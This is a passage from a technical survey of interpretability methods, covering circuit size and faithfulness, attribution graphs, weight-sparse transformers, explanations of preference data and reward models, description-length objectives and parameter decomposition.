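| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model appears simpler at 70%, but at 95% it needs eight times as many edges as the other model. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, so by that standard the first two rows compare fragments of circuits.

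A fixed penalty per edge, λ, has the same effect as choosing a threshold. In the ordinary model, going from 90% to 95% takes about 12,000 more edges, so the improvement outweighs the penalty only if λ is below roughly 0.05 / 12,000, or 0.000004. In the adversarially trained model, the same improvement takes about 1,000 edges, so λ only has to be below about 0.00005. If λ is between those values, only the adversarially trained model's circuit would reach 95%.

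The counts are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so "1,000" means somewhere between 512 and 1,000. A better search might also find smaller circuits. But the advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% appeared in all four models that passed Elimadi's checks, and again with different training text. The evidence covers one small model and one task on which both versions performed equally well.

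### One task, several mechanisms

A circuit also depends on which examples the researcher groups together as a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks in one dataset, where half the prompts were additions and half asked which object was in a particular box. They extracted a single circuit from it, containing the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B.

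The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where a score of 1 matches the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the two separate circuits. A researcher who believed the dataset contained one task would have found a small, faithful circuit and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

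Something similar can happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people or the word order, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested whether the circuits still worked when swapped between related variants. Of 136 pairs across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In one model, the circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

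Edge overlap only weakly predicted whether circuits would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for circuit pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer. This is one reason not to treat low overlap alone as proof of separate mechanisms.

The usual methods average each edge's importance over the whole dataset before choosing the top edges. An edge that matters for only a few examples has a low average, so a size limit can exclude it. To address this, Rai and colleagues grouped examples with similar patterns of important edges and then found a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the method largely separated the two variants without labels showing which variant each example came from. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits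 from random groups.

### Worst cases behind a good average

Even on a single well-defined task, a circuit's average error can hide inputs on which it fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones for each of three published circuits, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on all million pairs. For the name-prediction circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. For the year circuit, the average was 2.09 and the maximum 5.31, and the circuit's top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

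The name-prediction circuit did worst on an ordinary sentence in which Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. The model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". In the corrupted sentence, Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone. "Them" is a sensible ending for that sentence, so signals from it probably changed the circuit's prediction by entering through the excluded connections. When the researchers used only corrupted sentences with the same place and object, as in the original tests, the average divergence fell to 0.59. Some inputs still had very high divergence, and the circuit sometimes predicted the wrong name with high confidence.

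Several of the worst inputs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They also calculated that with about 1,050 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. That bound is useful for finding failures on one input in a hundred, but it doesn't limit how badly the circuit does on rarer ones.

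### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, which avoids averaging across a dataset. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute for the model's MLPs that imitates their output using a small number of active latents, much like an SAE. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active latent contributes directly to later latents and to the output.

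The full graph is too large to read, so they prune it by share of influence. They take the absolute size of every contribution and scale the contributions entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix of direct influences, the total influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

One pruning rule is to rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share, such as 80%. If four nodes had 50%, 31%, 12% and 7% of the influence, this rule would keep the first two. It would drop the third even if removing it changed the model's answer, because the rule measures influence within the graph, not the effect of an ablation. The rule does count a component working against the answer as much as one supporting it, because it uses absolute sizes.

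The substitute never copies the MLPs perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes. Each one records the difference between an MLP's real output and the substitute's output at one layer and one token. Error nodes connect to later nodes but have no incoming connections, because the method can't explain where the difference came from. When error nodes have a lot of influence, much of the computation is unexplained. But error nodes don't reveal a backup that was inactive on that prompt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that the original graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

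### Training models to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the model itself. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many components.

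"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested models in which most weights are zero on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, the paper searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed level when every other node was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall error on code.

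The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits and left the rest of each model intact. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This is better evidence than sufficiency alone, because a working backup elsewhere in the model would have preserved the behaviour. But the two GPT-2 circuits with 4.1% overlap also passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency, so passing them doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

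Correct predictions on new inputs provide stronger evidence for a circuit. One circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the full, unpruned model works the same way, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close too few brackets. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment should cause the opposite error. The full model made both errors.

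The published account of that circuit is still simpler than the model. In the model, a second attention layer amplifies the bracket signal. The researchers left that layer out of their description and strengthened the first layer's signal to compensate. They checked that this substitution did much less damage than deleting the second layer's contribution, so the omission seems reasonable. They also say that freezing nodes at their averages is an easier test than replacing them with values from other inputs, and that their circuits don't fully pass the stricter test.

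Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

Researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one to learn about the dense model. Maps called bridges translated activations between the two at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both examples used models with only four layers.

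These experiments show that the dense model's output responds to a direction corresponding to the sparse model's signal, but not that the dense model computes the signal in the same steps or has no other way to reach the answer. Dense models of similar ability also failed on very long lists, which suggests that they average brackets too, although another mechanism could fail in the same way.

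## Short lists of principles as explanations of preferences and reward models

Researchers use circuits to describe steps inside a model. They also try to explain preferences in ordinary sentences, such as "prefer the more polite answer". They usually start from pairwise preference data. Each item contains a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person or a model preferred, but not why.

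Developers use this data to train reward models, which are language models modified to output a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Training usually minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Developers then train a chatbot to write responses that score highly.

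Explaining a preference dataset is a different task from explaining a reward model. A dataset holds the choices of many people, and a researcher who has only the data can't ask them for their reasons, so the main test of a list of principles is how many choices it reproduces. A reward model is a single network, and anyone with access can test it further by editing a response and scoring it again. The model may also have learned patterns that the annotators never intended.

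### From choices to principles

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this by looking for the list that best reproduces existing choices:

argmax over c of agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here c is a list of principles, p_o is the original set of choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices that language model M makes when given the list. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. The complexity penalty is a hard limit of n principles.

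Their algorithm, ICAI, approximates this in five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. A clustering method groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and votes for the first response, the second or "not relevant".
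5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

The last step favours broad principles over accurate ones. The 10% rule would remove a principle that applied to 9% of pairs and was always right, even though its net gain would be nine votes per 100 pairs. A principle that applied to every pair and was right 52% of the time could stay, with a net gain of only four. The ranking has a similar effect. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97% of pairs and was right on 58% of them, a net gain of about 15 votes per 100 pairs. A principle favouring numbered lists was right 72% of the time but applied to only 18% of pairs, so its net gain was about 8.

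Short lists can still capture much of a set of preferences. When Findeis and colleagues built small datasets from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the recovered lists often closely matched the rules. They also reversed all the choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list, and 66% of new reversed choices with a list derived from 65 pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, so the result also depended on which model used them.

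On the original AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o did about as well without a list of principles as with one. A model that already tends to make the same choices as the annotators can score well whatever the list leaves out.

### The missing combination rule

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined what a list leaves unspecified. They used AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a collection of public votes on chatbot responses, with six language models, which gave 18 combinations. For each one, they selected 30 principles and compared several ways of turning them into a choice. In one, a language-model judge read the whole list and both responses. The others used only the votes of the individual principles. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each method reproduced:

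| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge and majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. On the other 27 of every 100 pairs, they made opposite choices despite using the same list. Based on the accuracy figures, the judge was right on about 15 of those 27 and majority vote on about 11.

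The list doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict, or how much weight each one has. The judge has to decide both, and it can also use criteria that aren't on the list. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the accuracy is a property of the list and the judge together, not of the list alone.

Suppose a list has two principles, one favouring more direct answers and the other favouring answers that mention serious risks. The first was right 70% of the time on past choices, and the second 60%. A user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response A says yes in one line. Response B takes slightly longer to reach its answer but warns of a dangerous interaction in people with kidney disease.

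- If the most accurate principle decides, directness comes first and A wins.
- If each principle counts in proportion to how much the responses differ, B wins. Say they differ by 1 point on directness and 4 points on risk. A then gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and B gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

Both methods follow the list. A majority vote would be tied one to one, and adding a near-duplicate of the first principle, such as "prefer the shorter response", would make A win.

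Some of the disagreement arises simply because many principles don't apply to most pairs. With one model on AlpacaEval, at least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the test pairs. When no principle applies, or the votes are tied, majority vote picks the first response. The judge still reproduced 68% of choices in that case, compared with 62% for majority vote, presumably by relying on its own preferences.

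Different models can interpret even a single principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured only 72% of the time. When one model was asked repeatedly, its answers agreed 81% of the time, so random variation accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement between models.

### Narrow principles and longer ones

Many of the original principles were about superficial details. One list for AlpacaEval favoured responses with more specific hashtags and without unnecessary spacing. One for PRISM favoured responses that didn't mention earlier recipe failures. These principles probably came from the first step, where the model tries to explain a single choice and can pick out any difference between the two texts.

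Clifford and colleagues' refined version, ICAI+, tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs. It drops candidates that apply to less than 2–4% of pairs or are right less than 55–60% of the time. If a candidate's accuracy is only slightly above that cutoff, a language model rewrites it using examples where it failed and where it worked. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the user asked for brevity.

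Refinement raised the majority vote's accuracy by about four points and the judge's by one. Agreement between the vote and the judge rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. In a separate test with ten-principle lists, rewritten principles did better than ones that had only passed the filter, so the rewriting itself helped. Rewriting hardly changed how often different models agreed about what a principle favoured.

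An exception to a principle supplies part of the missing combination rule. In the medicine example, "prefer the more direct answer, unless it omits a serious risk" would favour B. The limit is on the number of principles, not words, so adding an exception doesn't count towards it.

In an appendix, Clifford and colleagues varied the number of principles, using majority vote only. With refined principles, accuracy improved little beyond 20–30 principles. On Chatbot Arena it fell because weaker principles began to outvote better ones, so limiting the number of principles made the explanation more accurate there. But a principle that matters on one pair in 200 can change accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so a plateau in accuracy doesn't show that the list is complete.

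Limiting the list to 30 principles does not prevent overfitting either. Majority vote reproduced 69.5% of the choices used to select the original principles but only 60.7% of new ones.

Limiting the size of the combination rule can distort an explanation too. A decision tree checks one principle at a time and gives its choice at a leaf. Clifford and colleagues proved that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384. A tree that follows the first applicable principle in a fixed order needs only 2d + 1 leaves, or 59. A small tree will therefore tend to represent people as following a strict order of priorities, even if they weigh all the principles together.

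The experiments are consistent with this. With refined principles, the decision tree agreed with the priority rule on 95.5% of pairs and with majority vote on 83.7%. The tree was slightly less accurate than majority vote, but the difference was little more than the uncertainty in the figures.

Different lists can also fit the same choices about equally well. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 produced a list that emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini's list emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. When each model judged with its own list, DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of choices and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked these two lists because their scores were close, so the example shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show how common they are.

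### Testing explanations by editing responses

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trained language models to explain the scores of an existing reward model. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer lists traits that may have earned one response a higher score. To test a trait, another model adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both edited versions. A trait passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

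The explainer first learned from examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposed traits for 4,000 pairs, and the researchers trained it to prefer traits that passed the tests to traits that failed. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three traits for each. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, 38–48% of traits passed in both directions, up from 25–40% before the training on test results. When GPT-4o was asked directly, 35–38% passed. Even after the training, more than half of the explainer's traits failed in at least one direction.

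The test counts only the direction of a change, not its size. In one example, adding a clarification to one answer raised the score by 5.56, while removing a clarification from the other lowered it by only 0.33, and the test counted this as a full pass.

An edit can also change more than the trait it is meant to test. One user asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response gave a muddled answer that seemed to say cattle have wings. To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the editor added a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the new sentence was also clearer and more accurate than the rest of the answer. The opposite edit, which moved the correct statement later in the other response, is better evidence for directness. It lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

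Three traits per pair is a tight limit, and the training prompt also told the teacher model not to add weak ones. To describe one reward model overall, He and colleagues grouped the traits from 100 pairs, removed those specific to one task or subject, and ended with 15 general patterns. The edits test only the traits the explainer names, so they can't show how much of the score difference comes from small effects it left out. One could find out by removing all the named traits from the higher-scoring response and measuring how much of its advantage remains.

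### Reward models built on sparse autoencoders

Other researchers build a new reward model from parts that are meant to be readable. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, inserted an SAE halfway through a language model and removed the later layers. Their design, SARM, calculates the reward directly from the SAE's latents:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i and wᵢ is its learned weight. Only the k strongest latents can be active, and k was 144 for the version built on a 3-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o then described each latent based on texts that activated it.

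The sum is exact, so a list of all the active latents and their weights omits nothing from the final step. The uncertainty is about what the latents mean. SAE latents can have hidden gaps; the one for "starts with S", for example, missed "short". Zhang and colleagues tested one safety-related latent by rescaling its weight. Rewards rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Because the reward is a sum, changing a weight must change the reward wherever the latent is active. The experiment therefore shows that the latent is active mostly on the right responses, but not that it detects every safe one.

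Their tests of the size limit measured benchmark scores, not the effects of omitted latents. Raising k from 48 to 240 changed the overall average only from 62.0 to 62.9, but some category scores changed more. The "Focus" score fell from 83 to 71, while the "Ties" score rose from 52 to 59.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, limited the number of latents differently, by choosing 128 that were active more often on preferred responses and 128 more often active on rejected ones. For each response, they measured how far the model's activations pointed along each of the 256 latents' directions, and trained a small network to turn those measurements into a score. Accuracy fell with fewer than 128 latents per side and improved little or not at all with more.

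Choosing latents by the difference in how often they are active on preferred and rejected responses can leave out rare considerations. A latent active on 1% of preferred responses and no rejected ones has a difference of one point, so it ranks below a latent active on 50% of preferred responses and 45% of rejected ones, which has a difference of five. If the first latent detected that a response avoided dangerous medical advice, it could matter a lot on the few pairs where it was active.

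Liu and colleagues judged the directions mainly by accuracy, which is weak evidence that the model depends on these particular directions. On a safety dataset, the chosen directions gave 94.4% accuracy, random directions gave 93.0%, and the full activations gave 94.7%. When the reward model filtered training data for a chatbot, the chosen directions led to slightly better results than the full activations. But the researchers didn't ablate individual directions or measure the effects of those they left out. The small network also combines the measurements nonlinearly, so its score isn't a simple sum like SARM's.

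Both methods explain the reward models they create. If SparseRM ignores a rare consideration, that is a real property of SparseRM, but it isn't evidence about whether a reward model already in use does the same.

### Do short explanations over-report length and tone?

There is some evidence that short lists of principles can misdescribe the preferences in a dataset. Findeis and colleagues derived six lists from samples of 65 AlpacaEval pairs, and three of the lists included a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses. When they later tested similar principles on the whole dataset, one favouring overly long responses matched the preferences in 52% of the roughly 520 pairs where it applied, which is consistent with chance. One favouring redundant information matched them only 45% of the time. The small samples may have contributed more to this discrepancy than the limit on the list's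 length. The later test also used a different model and different wording.

On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, by contrast, the link between length and preference is real, since the same principle was right on 57–58% of several thousand pairs. This doesn't show that people chose responses because they were longer, as longer responses may also contain more useful information.

Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural bias in their lists. They suggest this is because the datasets were too small and the lists favour broad principles, while such biases often affect only a few pairs. Nobody has yet tested this by adding a rare bias to a dataset and checking whether it appears in a short list.

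RewardExplainer may report surface traits too readily because of how the researchers trained it. Its teacher's prompt listed unnecessary length, formatting and confident language as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets about exploiting reward models. He and colleagues also looked for biases only in pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. That is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't show how much surface traits matter overall.

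But the reward models do seem to rely on some of these traits. For RM-Mistral-7B, the explainer's list included padding, polished language and confident wording. He and colleagues added such traits to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. On a second test of bias, its score rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% with ordinary data. For another reward model, Skywork, scores on both tests were barely higher with the targeted data than with ordinary data.

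Some reward models are deliberately built to use response length. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave their reward model response length and a toxicity score as separate inputs, so an explanation of that model that mentions length describes part of its design.

Short descriptions can also hide surface traits. GPT-4o labelled one of SARM's positively weighted latents "ethical considerations", but the texts that activated it included a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. Another, labelled as guidance and support, was active on "Take care!" and a similar invitation to ask more. These latents may partly reward a friendly ending. Researchers could add the same closing line to good and bad answers and measure how much each latent changes the reward, which would help to separate tone from content.

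## Using description length as the objective

A limit on the number of principles ignores how long each one is. Similarly, a limit on the number of active latents ignores whether each was picked from a thousand latents or a million. Some researchers therefore measure complexity in bits.

### Counting the bits in an autoencoder's code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a model's activations to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the active latents for each token, and the receiver rebuilds the activations to within an agreed error. With L0 active latents out of D, the cost is at most about

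bits per token = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits needed to state how strongly a latent is active, and log₂ D is the number needed to state which latent it is.

Suppose a narrow dictionary has 1,024 latents and uses 20 per token, while a wide one has about a million (2²⁰), uses 14 and has the same reconstruction error. With B = 7, the costs are:

- narrow: 20 × (7 + 10) = 340 bits
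- wide: 14 × (7 + 20) = 378 bits

The wide dictionary is sparser, but its code is longer. If it needed only 12 latents per token, its code would take 324 bits, 16 fewer than the narrow dictionary's. But the sender also has to transmit the decoder. For activations with 768 dimensions, at 7 bits per number, the wide decoder takes about 5.6 billion bits, and saving 16 bits per token would offset that only after about 350 million tokens.

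Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-2. An SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly. They also considered a dictionary so wide that every possible 128-token text has its own latent, which gives an L0 of 1. They calculated that it needs 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits.

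The extreme dictionary's code length is therefore much closer to the SAE's than in the published figures, and the SAE's code is shorter partly because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance. A better argument against extreme sparsity is that a decoder that stores a separate vector for every activation is as long as the activations themselves, so it compresses nothing.

The researchers also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same error. When many latents were active, each one showed a small fragment of a digit. When very few were active, they resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code had an intermediate number of active latents, which represented pen strokes that several digits share. Because these SAEs compressed the images themselves, the result shows that minimising description length can recover reusable parts of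 data, but it doesn't show that this recovers a network's mechanisms.

### Feature splitting and absorption, in bits

In a toy model of feature splitting, where narrower latents replace a general one, the activations contain two features, A and B. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent code always has the lower L0. If the sender encodes each latent separately, stating whether it is active takes an average of

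H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is how often the latent is active. If each feature occurs on 10% of tokens, the totals are:

| Share of tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Minimising description length excludes the extra latent when the features are independent and includes it when they usually occur together. This improves on L0, which always favours splitting. But the result depends on how often the features coincide in the data, not on whether the model treats the combination as a feature of its own.

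Absorption shows how much depends on the code. In the earlier toy example, a parent feature was active on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%, always together with the parent. If the sender encodes each latent separately, the correct code takes H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 1.098 bits and the absorbed code takes H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.008, so the absorbed code is still shorter. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code for such cases that first states whether "animal" is active and mentions "bird" only if it is. With that code, the correct latents take

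H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) = 0.992 bits

and the ranking reverses, although neither the model nor the data has changed. No code can do better than 0.992 on average. However, a code that exploited the fact that the two absorbed latents never occur together would also reach 0.992, so the number of bits can't settle which latents are right.

The researchers restrict the code because people need to understand each latent separately. In their view, a shallow tree such as animal and bird allows this, but a code with arbitrary dependencies between latents would not.

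### Decomposing the weights

Other researchers look for short descriptions of a model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the case for doing so: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It works as follows:

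1. Create a set of components, each with the same shape as the network's full set of weights, and train them to add up to those weights.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
3. Keep only the components with the largest contributions, an average of k per input. Run the network with their sum as its weights, and train them to reproduce the original output.
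4. Penalise the active components for complexity, using a measure that approximates the rank of their matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it acts on.

The limit k and the rank penalty stand in for the number of bits needed to describe the mechanisms used on each input. Requiring the mechanisms to add up to the original weights is stricter than requiring them to match the outputs, because different weights can produce the same outputs.

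Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network squeezed five features into two dimensions and then restored them, using one column of its weight matrix for each feature. APD found all five columns. Singular value decomposition can find at most two components, because the matrix has rank two. APD's components pointed in almost the same directions as the real columns (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were only 89% as long.

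A second network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so its neurons had to help compute several functions. APD still found a component for each function, and did so again when the researchers split the neurons between two layers. Ablating components unrelated to the current input usually changed the output only slightly, but some components also computed part of a second function.

The method was fragile and often needed extensive tuning, and the researchers had to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms a real model uses at once. Each component needs as much memory as the whole network, and gradients give only a rough estimate of an ablation's effect. The rank penalty also favours mechanisms within one layer. If two networks perform essentially the same computation, but one spreads it across several layers, that network may count as more complex.

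### From toy networks to a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which need far less memory. They also replaced k with a learned importance score g, between 0 and 1, for each piece on each input. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

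where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. The network's output has to stay the same whatever the values of r, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero. A piece should therefore get a high score only if the network needs it.

On the five-feature network, the pieces were about 99% of the correct length. The method also worked on a version with an extra layer, on which APD had failed. But the two methods gave different results for the output weights of the 100-function network. APD had split them into about 100 components, one per function, whereas the new method found 50 pieces that were active together on every input, in effect one shared component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k.

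They had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, but another of their results supports this view. When they set their complexity penalty too high, their method also split the shared component into roughly one piece per function, and its reconstruction got worse. The excessive penalty made the network look more specialised than it was.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random ablations had missed rare combinations of ablations that ruined the output, so the new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to ablate. The final decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

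Some pieces described behaviour that a search for individual attention heads would have divided up. In the second layer, several heads attended to recent tokens, largely because of one pair of pieces that spanned them. Ablating the query half of that pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query piece had little effect.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which imitate a model's MLPs with a few active latents, used more latents as their dictionaries grew.

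Braun and colleagues argued that APD would avoid splitting because its components must add up to the original weights. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample. Someone could create a separate component for every training input that reproduces the model's output on that input alone, then add one leftover component so that the total matches the original weights. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table. VPD rules this out because these components would interfere with one another whenever the ablations left them switched on.

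The decomposition still misses a lot. With only the important pieces switched on, the average prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The search for harmful ablations raised the KL divergence between the ablated and original outputs to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a description to be robust only to the ablations that someone might realistically perform, rather than to every possible one, though they don't yet know how much robustness is enough. Suppose 10,000 unused mechanisms each add 0.001 to an output or subtract 0.001 from it at random. Their total is typically about plus or minus 0.1, but an adversary who removes all the negative ones raises it to about 5. A description that leaves out these mechanisms is therefore accurate under most ablations but not all.

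### Do networks themselves compress?

One argument for these methods is that a network must find regularities in its training data to do well on new data, and regularities make data compressible. If training favours short solutions, the argument goes, a short description of the network should use the same regularities and so resemble its mechanism.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested the first part of this argument in March. They assumed that a network trained on N examples behaves as if it chose the solution with the lowest

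total = bits to describe the solution + N × extra bits per label

The extra bits measure how much worse the solution predicts the labels than the best possible predictor. Suppose a shortcut takes 500 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a more accurate rule takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.1. With 2,000 examples, the totals are 1,500 bits for the shortcut and 5,200 for the rule. With 20,000, they are 10,500 and 7,000. Minimising the total therefore selects the shortcut below 11,250 examples and the rule above that.

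In the experiment, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. The digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on shape. In another setting, each image also had a watermark that predicted the answer better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. As the data grew, networks in this setting moved from shape to the watermarks, which wouldn't help on images from a new source. Across all the variations, the dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory assumes that they use one feature at a time.

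This is good evidence that compression predicts which features a network uses, at least on a small artificial task, but weaker evidence that a short explanation will describe the network's mechanism correctly. Marty and colleagues measured the length of a solution by how quickly the same kind of network learned it, much as the online code does for probes. A solution that is short by this measure may be long when a researcher writes it in latents, low-rank matrices or English. The experiment also tracked which feature the networks used, not how they computed it.

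Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a simple class of models will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. Modern networks belong to classes far too large for this guarantee to help, so recent accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual network that training produces. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good performance on new data, so a network's success doesn't prove that it has a short description.

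### When the shortest description departs from the mechanism

VPD has the same difficulty with backups as circuit pruning. If two parts of the weights can each produce the same output on some inputs, marking only one as important passes every ablation test, so the penalty favours leaving the other unmarked. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, so the backup's weights still appear in the decomposition, but their importance is zero on those inputs.

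VPD does better with parts that cancel each other out. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, so a test that only ablates all the unimportant parts together could drop the pair. VPD also ablates each part separately, which changes the output, so it has to keep both.

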